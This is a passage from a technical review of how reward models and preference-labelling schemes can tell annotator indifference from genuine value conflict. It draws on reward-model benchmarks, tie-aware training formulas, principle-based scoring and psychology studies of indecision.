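Suppose responses A and B have the same expected reward and their rewards vary independently. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If both are 1.5, it predicts that 19% will call it a tie, 24% will significantly prefer A, and 24% will significantly prefer B. This kind of model can therefore distinguish a pair that most annotators consider tied from one that divides them, which a single score per response can't do.

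To find divided pairs, Zhang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the two standard deviations from the distance between the two expected rewards. A low result meant a pair was probably divided. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classification model to predict the probability of each score from 1 to 5. It flagged responses for which scores of 1 or 5 were likely.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
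|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, trained only on which response won | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on ties and strength of preference too | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classification | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

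The better mean-and-variance model detected divided pairs more often than chance without losing accuracy, and it clearly beat an older version that ignored ties and the strength of preferences. This suggests the labels for ties and preference strength matter as well as the variance output, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

Even 0.648 is a modest score. If the detector's results for strongly divided pairs and for other pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 38% of the strongly divided pairs also flags 20% of the rest. Only 12% of the HelpSteer2 test pairs were strongly divided, so about four in five of the flagged pairs would be false alarms.

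The most divisive cases may be easier to find. Zhang and colleagues used the classification model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the top 50. Some chatbots complied with 21 of these prompts while others refused, and eight prompts were ambiguous. WildBench's AI judge favoured the complying response in all 21. In six of the ambiguous cases, one chatbot asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other response in five of them. Likely norm clashes did appear near the top, which is encouraging, but without a count for the rest of the benchmark, it's hard to say how much the ranking helped.

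The mean-and-variance detector could also mistake ties for divided pairs. In training, Zhang and colleagues could allow for the fact that a person who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other, but they left this out when they looked for divided pairs. Two nearly identical answers to a question about abortion could each get a wide curve because people disagree about that kind of answer. The detector could then flag the pair as divided even if everyone rates the two answers as equal.

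Fang and colleagues also point out that if a model of this type learns only from which response won, the data can't determine the scale, because doubling every expected reward and every standard deviation leaves all its predictions the same. Zhang and colleagues' better model avoids this because its cut-offs for ties and slight preferences set the scale. Doubling also wouldn't change which responses rank as most divisive, since all the standard deviations grow by the same factor. But Fang and colleagues found that expected rewards and standard deviations remained strongly correlated in a model trained on HelpSteer2 vote shares, so the standard deviations partly repeated the information in the expected rewards.

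Their remedy adds two rough labels to each response, showing whether its quality passes a low threshold and a high one. This weakened the correlation and raised accuracy. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on the original RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on where the labels came from. They did not test whether the widths identify divided pairs.

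*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) takes a more flexible approach. Its model refines random noise into a score, so repeated runs on the same response give a distribution of scores. Unlike a bell curve, this distribution can have several peaks, such as one at low scores and another at high ones. The underlying language model is still a version of Llama 3.

Wang and colleagues compared these scores with several people's helpfulness ratings of the same response in HelpSteer2. The model's scores fell into separate groups for 37.6% of responses when the human ratings were within a point of each other, 55.5% when they were at least two points apart, and 63.2% when they included both low and high ratings. Separate groups were more common when people disagreed more, but many were false alarms. Because only 43.5% of responses had ratings at least two points apart,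 nearly half of the responses with separate groups of scores had human ratings within a point of each other.

This test was also about disagreement over single responses. None of these studies shows whether a reward model that predicts a spread can separate tied pairs from divided ones, although the datasets contain enough answers to check this.

### Equally good answers in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that covers only ties. It has 102 handwritten prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that each have several equally correct answers. A good reward model should give "red" and "green" similar scores and rate both well above a wrong answer.

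The Ties score combines two requirements. Every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" 5 and 4, and the wrong answer "brown" 1. The correct answers are 1 point apart and "green" leads "brown" by 3, so the model meets both requirements. If "green" got 2 instead, the model would meet only the first requirement, because the correct answers would be 3 points apart and "green" would lead "brown" by only 1.

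| Model | Ties score |
|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 |
| LMUnit, based on Qwen2.5 72B | 90.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Qwen3 4B | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 |

These scores are from 2025, and comparable ones for the strongest models of 2026 are scarce. *VERA* (2026), an October paper on AI judges, still cites the two LMUnit results as its published reference points. Its own version of the test ignores the margins and considers only which answers a judge selects, so its results aren't comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties prompts because they don't fit its evaluation setting, and *EnGRICH* (2026) also uses only the other five parts of the benchmark. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) does report Ties scores. Ordinary reward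 models based on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters score 5.5 and 6.1, so reward models can still do poorly when several answers are equally correct.

The prompts test equal merit, not norm gaps, because accuracy applies to both "red" and "green" and rates them equally. They include no divided pairs, so a reward model could get a perfect score and still be falsely confident about every norm clash. A high score also doesn't guarantee margins near zero between correct answers, because the score is relative and two correct answers can be far apart as long as the wrong answers are further away.

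### Adding a margin to the training penalty

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) come closer to comparing gaps with contested cases. They sorted 150 pairs from six datasets by whether the prompt had one correct answer or several, and by whether the two responses were distinguishable or just paraphrases. Paraphrases resemble norm gaps. Prompts with several correct answers are a much broader group, which could include matters of taste, equal merit and norm clashes.

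Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The researchers averaged these estimates and compared them with the predictions of a popular reward model based on DeBERTa-V3, a small language model. The model's predictions were off by an average of 26 percentage points on prompts with several correct answers and 16 points on prompts with one. The average error was 18 points when the two responses were paraphrases and 24 when they were distinguishable. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that reward models handle ties better than divided pairs, although the annotators here were guessing what other people would prefer.

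To improve the predictions, Padmakumar and colleagues had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times and turned the result into a required margin, m. A ten-to-nothing result gives m = 1, and a five-to-five result gives m = 0. The penalty for each pair then becomes:

penalty = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31 when m = 0 and 0.69 when m = 1. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the ten judgements agree. When the judgements are split, the pair gets the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty, which still pushes the scores apart.

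| Test pairs | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers (106) | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| One correct answer (44) | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| Paraphrases (26) | 0.631 | 0.652 |
| Distinguishable responses (124) | 0.640 | 0.686 |

The correlations with people's estimated preferences mostly rose, but only slightly, and a gain of 0.02 on 26 paraphrases could easily be chance. The method also depends on Llama's ten answers resembling those of ten different people. If Llama consistently picks the longer response, it may give the same answer all ten times on a pair that divides human annotators, and training will then require an even larger margin.

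Even if the ten answers matched a human vote, an even split would give m = 0 whether it came from a norm gap or a norm clash.

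## What people do when they are indifferent or torn

Votes and margins don't show whether an annotator had no reason to prefer either response or strong reasons on both sides. Asking the annotator might, but how much the answer would reveal depends on what people do when they are indifferent or torn. Psychologists have studied this mainly through surveys, shopping and moral dilemmas. Their research rarely involves chatbots, so it suggests how a torn annotator might behave, but not how many annotators are torn.

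### Mixed feelings and neutral answers

The psychologists John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson argued in 1994 that positive and negative evaluations are separate. Often one rises as the other falls, but either can change alone, and both can rise together. Measuring an attitude therefore takes two ratings, one positive and one negative. A single scale from "very bad" to "very good" puts neutral people, who are low on both, in the middle along with conflicted people, who are high on both. Flanigan and Si match their indifferent and conflicted states to these two cases.

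Researchers can measure the two sides by asking about each one separately. In a method that Kalman Kaplan published in 1972, people rate only the good qualities of something, ignoring the bad ones, and then do the reverse. The two ratings give a measure of ambivalence:

ambivalence = (positive + negative) − size of (positive − negative)

This has the same form as total evidence minus the size of the net evidence. On a scale from 0 to 3, ratings of 3 and 3 give an ambivalence of 6, ratings of 3 and 1 give 2, and ratings of 0 and 0 give 0. A developer could similarly ask annotators how strong the case for each response is, without giving them a list of principles.

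A neutral answer can also mean that someone has no opinion. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited* (2014), Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked survey respondents who had chosen the middle answer whether they held a neutral view or had no view. Most had no view, and counting them as "don't know" changed the survey's results. The study wasn't designed to count people with mixed feelings, but it suggests that annotators who press a "tie" button could include some who never formed a judgement, perhaps because they couldn't follow the medical details, as well as those who are indifferent or torn.

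### Putting off a choice

*Choice under Conflict* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) showed that adding an option can make shoppers less likely to buy anything. This would never happen if shoppers simply bought the most valuable option whenever it was good enough. Tversky and Shafir asked people to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale of CD players, and varied what was on offer.

| On offer | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
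|---|---|---|---|
| A popular Sony for $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| The same Sony, or a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| The same Sony, or an ordinary Aiwa for $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Adding the better Aiwa gave people another good option but made them more likely to wait. Adding the ordinary Aiwa, which was worse value than the Sony, made them less likely to wait. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both have two players. In those rows, people waited almost twice as often when each player had an advantage over the other.

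In economic theories of search, people put off choosing when no option is attractive or when looking further is worthwhile. Dhar (1997) contrasts this with a psychological explanation, that people also put off choosing to avoid a difficult trade-off. Dhar's experiments support the psychological explanation, since people chose neither option more often when the two were close in attractiveness. But people can be either indifferent or torn between two close options, and putting off the choice doesn't show which.

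Researchers are still debating how conflict affects deferral. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (2023), Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson note that the 1992 and 1997 work makes two different comparisons, comparing a trade-off with either a single option or a pair with a clear winner. The CD player example is good evidence that conflict can lead people to wait, but the effect may be larger or smaller for other choices.

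People also defer decisions for reasons that have little to do with norm gaps or clashes. In a small experiment that Su (2023) presented as a conference poster, similarity between the options made people more likely to defer, but the best predictor of deferral was that the options were poor overall. Of the participants, 28 deferred less than about 20% of the time and 17 deferred more often. According to *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015), people also put off a decision partly because it is important.

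*The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* reports five studies in which time pressure made people defer less when the choice involved high conflict, but not when conflict was low. Annotators who are paid by the item and work quickly might therefore skip an "undecided" button in the high-conflict cases, where it would be most informative.

### Coin flips and kidneys

Moral choices are closer to the norm clashes that worry AI developers. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people recruited online to decide which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. One group of 60 had to pick a patient. A second group of 62 could also choose to "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney". Both groups saw the same 15 pairs of patients.

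The second group chose the coin 30% of the time. McElfresh and colleagues used the two groups to test two common ways of handling undecided answers. In the group without the coin, the more popular patient in each pair got an average of 83% of the votes. In the group with the coin, the average was 89% when coin flips were dropped and 77% when each flip counted as half a vote for each patient. Both differences from 83% were too large to be plausible as chance.

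If the two groups were otherwise alike, and people who picked a patient would have picked the same one without the coin-flip option, then about 71% of those who chose the coin flip would have picked the more popular patient without that option. Undecided people who have to choose evidently lean the same way as people who have decided, but less strongly.

The totals conceal large differences between pairs. The last column below gives the margin that a Bradley-Terry model would fit to the forced votes.

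| Pair | With a coin: more popular patient | With a coin: other patient | With a coin: flip | Forced vote | Best-fitting margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 5 | 35 | 54–6 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 51 | 3 | 8 | 54–6 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 29 | 8 | 25 | 43–17 | 0.9 |
| 11 | 41 | 12 | 9 | 43–17 | 0.9 |

Pairs 10 and 12 had identical forced votes, so training on those votes would push a reward model toward equal confidence in both. But most people wanted to flip a coin for pair 10, while only 8 of 62 did for pair 12. This is some of the clearest evidence that a forced choice can make a case look settled when people would rather not decide it.

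The people who wanted to flip a coin may not have been torn. McElfresh and colleagues describe a choice between two patients who are identical except that one has one fewer drink a week. Participants overwhelmingly gave that patient the kidney when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. There is little reason to favor the other patient, so many of them probably thought one drink was too small a difference to matter. When forced to choose, they all relied on that small difference. A large margin in forced choices can therefore come from a case that is nearly a norm gap, as well as from a clash.

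People may choose a coin flip between two patients for reasons other than being undecided. McElfresh and colleagues mention that some may firmly believe a lottery is fairest, and others may not want to be responsible for a death. These reasons have little bearing on a choice between two wordings of headache advice, so annotators might use an "undecided" button much less often.

McElfresh and colleagues studied the reasons for indecision in a larger survey, in which 132 people with the coin option each judged 40 randomly generated pairs. They left out the 26 people who never used the coin option. For each of the others, they fitted several mathematical models to half of that person's answers and tested them on the other half.

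| When the model expects a coin flip | People it fitted best (of 106) |
|---|---|
| The patients are too similar in overall value | 29 |
| Both patients have strong claims | 22 |
| The patients are very different in overall value | 11 |
| Both patients have weak claims | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |
| General-purpose models with no theory of indecision | 36 |

No single explanation worked for everyone. Conflict may still be a reason for indecision even though the fifth model, which McElfresh and colleagues call conflict-based, failed. That model defines conflict so strictly that one small disadvantage can stop a much better patient from being chosen. Flanigan and Si describe their own version of conflict as a hybrid of the first two models in the table, the two that did best among the theories.

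It is hard to tell from these results which theory is right, because 20 answers is little data for modeling one person. For the median participant, the strong-claims model gave the actual answers a typical probability of 44%, compared with 39% for the conflict-based model and 33% for guessing among the three options. Also, participants who choose a coin flip when two patients are similar in overall value could be either indifferent or evenly torn.

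Language models can learn to express indecision roughly as often as people do without learning when indecision is appropriate. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), fine-tuning them on kidney dilemmas made them agree with people more and express indecision more often, but they still misjudged when to be undecided. An AI annotator's "undecided" rate could therefore look realistic even if its individual answers were a poor guide to which pairs people find hard.

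### Asking about conflict directly

People can also pick an answer and separately report how torn they felt. Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo (2019), in *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas*, asked for both in three studies with a total of 464 participants. In each dilemma, killing one person would save others. The weakest case for killing involved pushing a bystander with a nosebleed into a shark pool to save five people who had fallen in. One of the strongest involved pushing a man off a roof as he was about to throw a grenade at five people. Participants rated the killing on a four-point scale from "totally wrong" to "totally right", then rated how much conflict they had felt, from none to high.

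In all three studies, people who chose "totally wrong" or "totally right" reported less conflict than people who chose one of the two answers in between. Average conflict was highest in dilemmas where the case for killing was moderately strong and clearly lower where it was strongest. It was also somewhat lower in the shark dilemma, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

People felt more torn when they went against the answer a dilemma favored. In the shark dilemma, people more willing to approve of the killing reported more conflict, while in the grenade dilemma, people less willing to approve of it reported more.

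These dilemmas are all norm clashes, since "don't kill" opposes "save more lives", yet many participants felt little or no conflict. Knowing which principles clash is therefore not enough to predict who will be torn, because the strength of the reasons on each side and the person's own priorities also matter. Rosas and colleagues included no trivial choices, so their studies don't test whether people report conflict in clashes but not in gaps. They also asked participants how intense the conflict was if they had experienced any, which may have prompted some people to report it.

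Timing annotators appears to be a weak substitute for asking them whether they are torn. In the one study that timed each judgement, slower answers went with more reported conflict, but the correlation was only 0.28. People who answered "totally right" reported relatively little conflict but were not reliably faster. Timing would probably be an even weaker signal for preference pairs, because an annotator's speed also depends on the length of the responses.

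Interviews can show more of what a single choice involves. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) had people talk through decisions about which patient should get a kidney. One participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20 more. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

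Flanigan and Si later obtained the transcripts of 20 interviews, each with three comparisons, and searched them for five signs of indecision: saying the choice was difficult, changing one's mind mid-sentence, going back and forth, hedging, and discomfort with having to choose. They coded the transcripts by hand and, separately, with Claude Opus 4.6. At least one sign appeared in 18 of the 20 interviews, and 8 participants showed signs in two or more comparisons, so between 26 and 34 of the 60 comparisons contained some sign of indecision.

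This count is generous because it treats phrases such as "I guess" as hedging, and people often use them when they think aloud. It also doesn't separate torn participants from indifferent ones, although few people would worry about a choice that didn't matter to them. A dataset of forced choices would have recorded 60 preferences without any of the hedging.

### Simulating undecided people who have to choose

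Flanigan and Si simulated people whose priorities they had set, so that they could measure exactly how much forced answers distort what a model learns. Experiments with real people can't show this because nobody knows the participants' true priorities. Each candidate had five features, and each simulated person gave the features different weights. A learning algorithm estimated the weights from forced comparisons, assuming the answers followed the Bradley-Terry model. Flanigan and Si repeated this for 40 sets of true weights, with both thresholds for indecision at 0.25.

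Simulated people answered as the algorithm expected when they had a clear preference. When they were indifferent or conflicted, they either still followed the Bradley-Terry model, which is the ideal case, or behaved in one of the three other ways shown in the table.

| What undecided people do | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important priority that favours either option | 1.1% | 17% |
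| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is how much worse the algorithm's choices are than the best ones, as a share of the typical difference between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is the largest possible loss in a single decision, as a share of the largest possible difference.

In these three cases, the error in the weights was between 14% and 24% of the maximum, but the choices were usually close to the best possible. Slightly wrong weights often select the same candidate as the right ones. They lead to much worse choices when two candidates differ mainly on the features whose weights are wrong. These rare cases may matter more for a reward model than the averages suggest, because training pushes a chatbot towards whatever the scores overrate.

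Two of the habits also biased the weights in a predictable direction. When people fell back on their most important priority, its weight came out too high in 38 of the 40 runs. The average excess was 0.13, with all the weights adding up to 1. When people favoured candidates similar to themselves, the weights moved towards their own features in 35 runs. Similarly, if torn annotators usually settle on the safer reply, a model would overestimate how much they value caution.

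In the kidney experiment, undecided people who had to choose mostly favoured the more popular patient, which suggests that a fair coin is the least realistic of the four habits. That result can't distinguish the ideal case from following one important priority, which matters because only the ideal case left the weights undistorted.

### One "undecided" answer or two

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people say they were undecided. In one version, people could report indifference and conflict separately, and in another they had a single "undecided" answer for both. For comparison, one algorithm learned from ideal forced choices, and another discarded every undecided answer. The table gives the results when both thresholds were 0.4.

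| What the algorithm learns from | Error in the weights after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, indifference and conflict | 0.7% of the maximum | 0.03% |
| Ideal forced choices | 8% | 1.2% |
| Preferences only, with undecided answers discarded | 17% | 1.8% |

Using the undecided answers worked much better than forcing a choice, even when the forced choices followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Forced choices did better only when both thresholds were so high that people were undecided about almost everything. An algorithm that had to learn the thresholds did almost as well as one that knew them in advance.

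An undecided answer can reveal more about how a person weighs their principles than a forced choice does. Suppose a person has only two principles, with weights w and 1 − w. The first favours reply A by 0.8, the second favours reply B by 0.8, and both thresholds are 0.25. The net evidence is then 0.8 × (2w − 1), and the total is always 0.8. Ignoring noise, a forced choice of A shows only that w is at least 0.5, while a report of conflict shows that w is between 0.375 and 0.625, a range half as wide.

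Discarding undecided answers wastes this information and leaves a biased sample, because the missing answers all come from close or unimportant cases. At thresholds of 0.6, the algorithm that discarded them still had 31% of the maximum error after 100 questions, and it might never have found the right weights. Drago and colleagues report that discarding such comparisons is a common workaround, and argue that refusing to decide can be a reasonable response to conflicting objectives.

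In the last comparison, algorithms with a single "undecided" answer learned almost exactly as fast as those that could tell indifference from conflict. This counts against the idea that developers need to separate gaps from clashes. Offering a separate answer for each seems to add almost nothing if the aim is to learn someone's weights with as few questions as possible.

A likely reason is that the algorithm already had each option's rating on every feature. In the example with two principles, the total evidence is 0.8 whatever the weights are, so "undecided" can only mean conflict. If two replies have identical ratings on every feature, "undecided" can only mean indifference. The answer is ambiguous only when it's unclear whether the person cares about the features that differ, and answers to other questions soon help to clarify that.

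The algorithm can also use those ratings and the learned weights to identify afterwards which undecided answers were conflicts. Ordinary preference data lack the ratings, so developers who use such data would still need the separate buttons in Saravanan and colleagues' proof.

The simulation also measured only how well the algorithm recovered weights and made choices. It didn't test whether developers could find the pairs that need a new rule or those where somebody has to weigh competing principles. Two algorithms that do equally well in the simulation could differ greatly in how well they help developers find these pairs.

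Both versions assume that people report their state accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people might overuse an "undecided" answer to save effort. They also note that their algorithm picked the most informative questions as it went along, so the benefit could be smaller with a fixed or random set of pairs, which is how developers often collect preference data. The research on deferral and coin flips shows that people also decline to choose because both options are bad, the decision is important, or they think a lottery is fair. Buttons marked "indifferent" and "conflicted" would not let them report these reasons accurately.

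## Ways to represent the difference

A developer can tell a norm gap from a norm clash only if the labels record the difference and the reward model's output can express it. Forced-choice labels and single-score outputs can't do this. Researchers have tried several formats that hold more information, mostly for other purposes, and each distinguishes some of the cases in the headache example but not others.

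### Letting annotators declare a tie

The simplest change is to let annotators answer "tie". About half a century ago, statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapts two of their formulas for training language models.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper argued in 1967 that judges can't perceive very small differences in quality, so they declare a tie when the difference falls below some threshold. If m is A's margin over B and α is the threshold, A wins with probability sigmoid(m − α), B wins with probability sigmoid(−m − α), and they tie with the remaining probability.

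Roger Davidson's formula, from 1970, keeps the odds of A against B the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, however many ties there are:

P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2) + 2ν)

A and B share the remaining probability in the ratio e^m to 1, and the constant ν controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues assume that two equally good responses tie half the time, which gives ν = 1 and α = log 3, or about 1.1. At a margin of zero, Davidson's formula then gives a tie probability of 2 / (1 + 1 + 2) = 50%, leaving 25% for each response.

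| Margin | Bradley-Terry: A wins | Rao-Kupper: A wins | Rao-Kupper: tie | Davidson: A wins | Davidson: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 48% | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| 3 | 95% | 87% | 11% | 67% | 30% |

Chen and colleagues built both formulas into Direct Preference Optimization. Training then widens the margin when one response is labelled the winner and pulls it towards zero when the label is a tie. Developers often discard tied pairs instead, as Meta did with pairs of similar responses when training Llama 3.

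In tests on translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs made ordinary Direct Preference Optimization perform worse, because it has to treat the slightly better response as a clear winner. The two new versions learned from the same pairs, labelled as ties, without performing worse. The ties also kept the trained models closer to the reference model.

However, these ties were chosen automatically, not labelled by people. For translation, the researchers generated 32 translations of each sentence and took the two with the closest scores on an automatic measure of quality. For summaries, they trained an initial model and took the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often give large margins to pairs on which annotators disagree, so the method used for summaries would probably class many norm clashes as clear wins.

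Human labels would avoid that problem, but annotators who feel torn may also choose "tie", so training would still pull the margin to zero for both clashes and gaps.

The two formulas can also miss a difference that the labels record. Suppose 100 annotators all press "tie" for the two wordings, but when choosing between the aspirin and the doctor, 50 firmly choose the aspirin and 50 the doctor. The best-fitting margin is zero for both pairs, and with ν = 1 Davidson's formula predicts 50% ties for both, because ν is the same for the whole dataset. A mean-and-variance reward model can fit both pairs.

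Confusing the two kinds of tie could do harm in a newer use of tied data. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes training a model on pairs of equally good responses that differ in some irrelevant feature, so that it stops relying on that feature. For example, pairs of equally good answers of different lengths would train a model not to reward length for its own sake. The method selects the ties to which a model trained on the original data gives the largest margins. Under certain assumptions about how the ties are distributed, this selection is, to a first approximation, the best way to reduce the model's reliance on such features.

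This method seems sensible for norm gaps. But if the ties include pairs where annotators were torn between recommending aspirin and recommending a doctor, and the first model confidently prefers the doctor, the method would select those pairs. Training on them would teach the model to ignore caution, which is a relevant feature.

One way to avoid this is to check whether tied items have different strengths. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does so for AI-edited images. Trained annotators gave each image two scores from 1 to 4, one for how well it followed the user's instruction and one for visual quality. Wu and colleagues observe that when two images tie overall, often one follows the instruction better and the other looks better. They enter such a pair in the training data twice, with opposite labels, and report that training became more stable.

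The two sets of scores distinguish a trade-off from a pair that is equal on both dimensions, but they require twice as many ratings. The opposite labels lose this distinction, because together they pull the margin to zero, as a tie does. The reward model predicts the two dimensions separately, but both of its training objectives use only a combination of them. Nothing in those objectives seems to force the first prediction to be about instructions and the second about visual quality.

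### Scoring each principle separately

Separate scores can show a clash, but telling equal merit from a norm gap also requires judging whether each principle is relevant. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model called Kaleido to predict whether a value, right or duty is relevant to an everyday action, and then whether it supports the action, opposes it, or could do either depending on the context.

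For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty and the friend's well-being are both relevant, with honesty opposing the lie and the friend's well-being supporting it, while economic well-being is irrelevant. For driving at the speed limit, Kaleido's output lists efficiency in favour, safety against, and the right to freedom of movement as a value that could count either way. The "either way" answer is useful when a missing fact about the user would decide the matter.

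To build the training data, Sorensen and colleagues had GPT-4 list the relevant values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations that people had typed into an online demo, which produced 218,000 entries. Crowdworkers checked a tenth of the data, with three workers for each entry. All three approved the entry in 91% of cases and agreed with its label as supporting or opposing in 87%. Workers were also asked to add anything missing, and they made a suggestion only 0.35% of the time, though some may not have tried very hard.

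The relevance labels are weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers used values that GPT-4 had listed for other situations as examples of irrelevant values. Kaleido therefore learned mainly to reject values about a different subject, which is easier than deciding whether "avoid professional advice" is relevant to a remark about rich and poor people.

Kaleido also judges one action at a time, but a principle can be relevant to each reply in a preference pair without being relevant to the choice between them. Accuracy, for example, matters for both "rest and drink some water" and "drink some water and rest", but it gives no reason to prefer either. It might be better to count a principle as relevant to a pair if some new fact about the user could make it favour one reply, as an allergy could when the replies recommend aspirin and ibuprofen. If no principle on the list is relevant in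 this sense, the pair is a norm gap.

Some newer reward models take a written principle as part of their input. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained one that takes a principle, a prompt and several responses, reasons about them, and then scores and ranks the responses. The principle can be almost anything, such as "favour responses using clear, concise language" or several criteria in order of priority. The same two responses can therefore be ranked in opposite orders under different principles, without retraining the model.

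Yu and colleagues created the correct answers for their benchmark by having four AI judges score every response from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the principle. They then kept the longest ranking in which at least three judges supported each comparison. The scale has no mark for "does not apply", so a judge has to pick a number even when the principle is irrelevant. If the judge gives both responses a 3, the result is the same as for two responses that follow a relevant principle equally well.

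*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) reduces the task to a yes-or-no question about whether a single response satisfies a given principle. The reward is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". If the model gives a 95% chance that "see a doctor" satisfies "refers the user to an expert", and a 5% chance that "take an aspirin" does, the rewards are 2.9 and −2.9. The rewards could be reversed for the principle "offers quick relief".

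A developer could use these rewards to calculate Flanigan and Si's two sums. The doctor scores 5.9 higher on one principle and the aspirin scores 5.9 higher on the other, so if the two principles have equal weight, the net evidence is zero and the total is large. The reward model doesn't supply the weights, so the developer would have to set them or learn them from people's choices.

Wang and colleagues' model has no "does not apply" answer either. Two confident yeses suggest equal merit, but two confident noes could mean either that both replies fail the principle or that it doesn't apply. For example, neither reply may satisfy "explains the code clearly" because the question isn't about code. The training data contain few such cases, because the principles come from annotators' written comments on each response, and people rarely comment on principles that don't matter.

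The way the researchers filtered those comments probably removed many norm clashes too. They had a language model extract about 1.2 million principles from the comments, then kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had mentioned something similar. About 100,000 remained, or 1.27 for each comment. If one annotator praises the aspirin reply for offering quick relief and another complains that it doesn't mention a doctor, neither principle is kept. The researchers also dropped the 13.8% of principles that a response only partly satisfied. They accepted losing some correct labels to get clean ones, but the resulting list is a poor record of what people weigh differently.

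Scoring by principle need not make a reward model less accurate. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests whether a model can recognise correct answers, the quick version of the NVIDIA model scored 76.3%, compared with 68.9% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, the scores were 83.6% and 78.5%. However, the researchers gave the NVIDIA model a principle suited to each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every question, its scores fell to 70.9% on JudgeBench and 81.9% on RM-Bench. Much of its advantage on JudgeBench therefore came from the researchers matching principles to categories in advance.

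### Counting the evidence

Principles describe the reasons for a choice, while another approach describes how much evidence a model has about the answer and whether that evidence is consistent. This approach comes from subjective logic, a theory of reasoning with uncertain opinions, and researchers have used it mainly to find inputs that a classifier wasn't trained for.

In this approach, the model gives each possible answer a count instead of a probability. Each count starts at 1, so counts of (1, 1) for A and B mean that there is no evidence at all, and (50, 50) means 49 observations for each. The average prediction is 50% in both cases. Hu and Khan (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, distinguish them with two measures. Vacuity is uncertainty from a lack of evidence, and dissonance is uncertainty from conflicting evidence:

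vacuity = number of possible answers / sum of the counts

belief in an answer = (its count − 1) / sum of the counts

dissonance = (belief in A + belief in B) − size of (belief in A − belief in B)

The last formula gives dissonance when there are only two possible answers. It is Kaplan's formula for ambivalence, with beliefs in place of people's ratings of the good and bad qualities. With more than two answers, the general formula compares each belief with all the others.

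For (50, 50), the counts add up to 100, so vacuity is 2/100 = 0.02. Each belief is 49/100 = 0.49, and dissonance is 0.98 − 0 = 0.98. For (1, 1), vacuity is 2/2 = 1, and both beliefs and dissonance are 0.

| Counts for A and B | Observations | Average chance of A | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | None | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1 for each | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (50, 50) | 49 for each | 50% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
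| (99, 1) | 98 for A | 99% | 0.02 | 0 |

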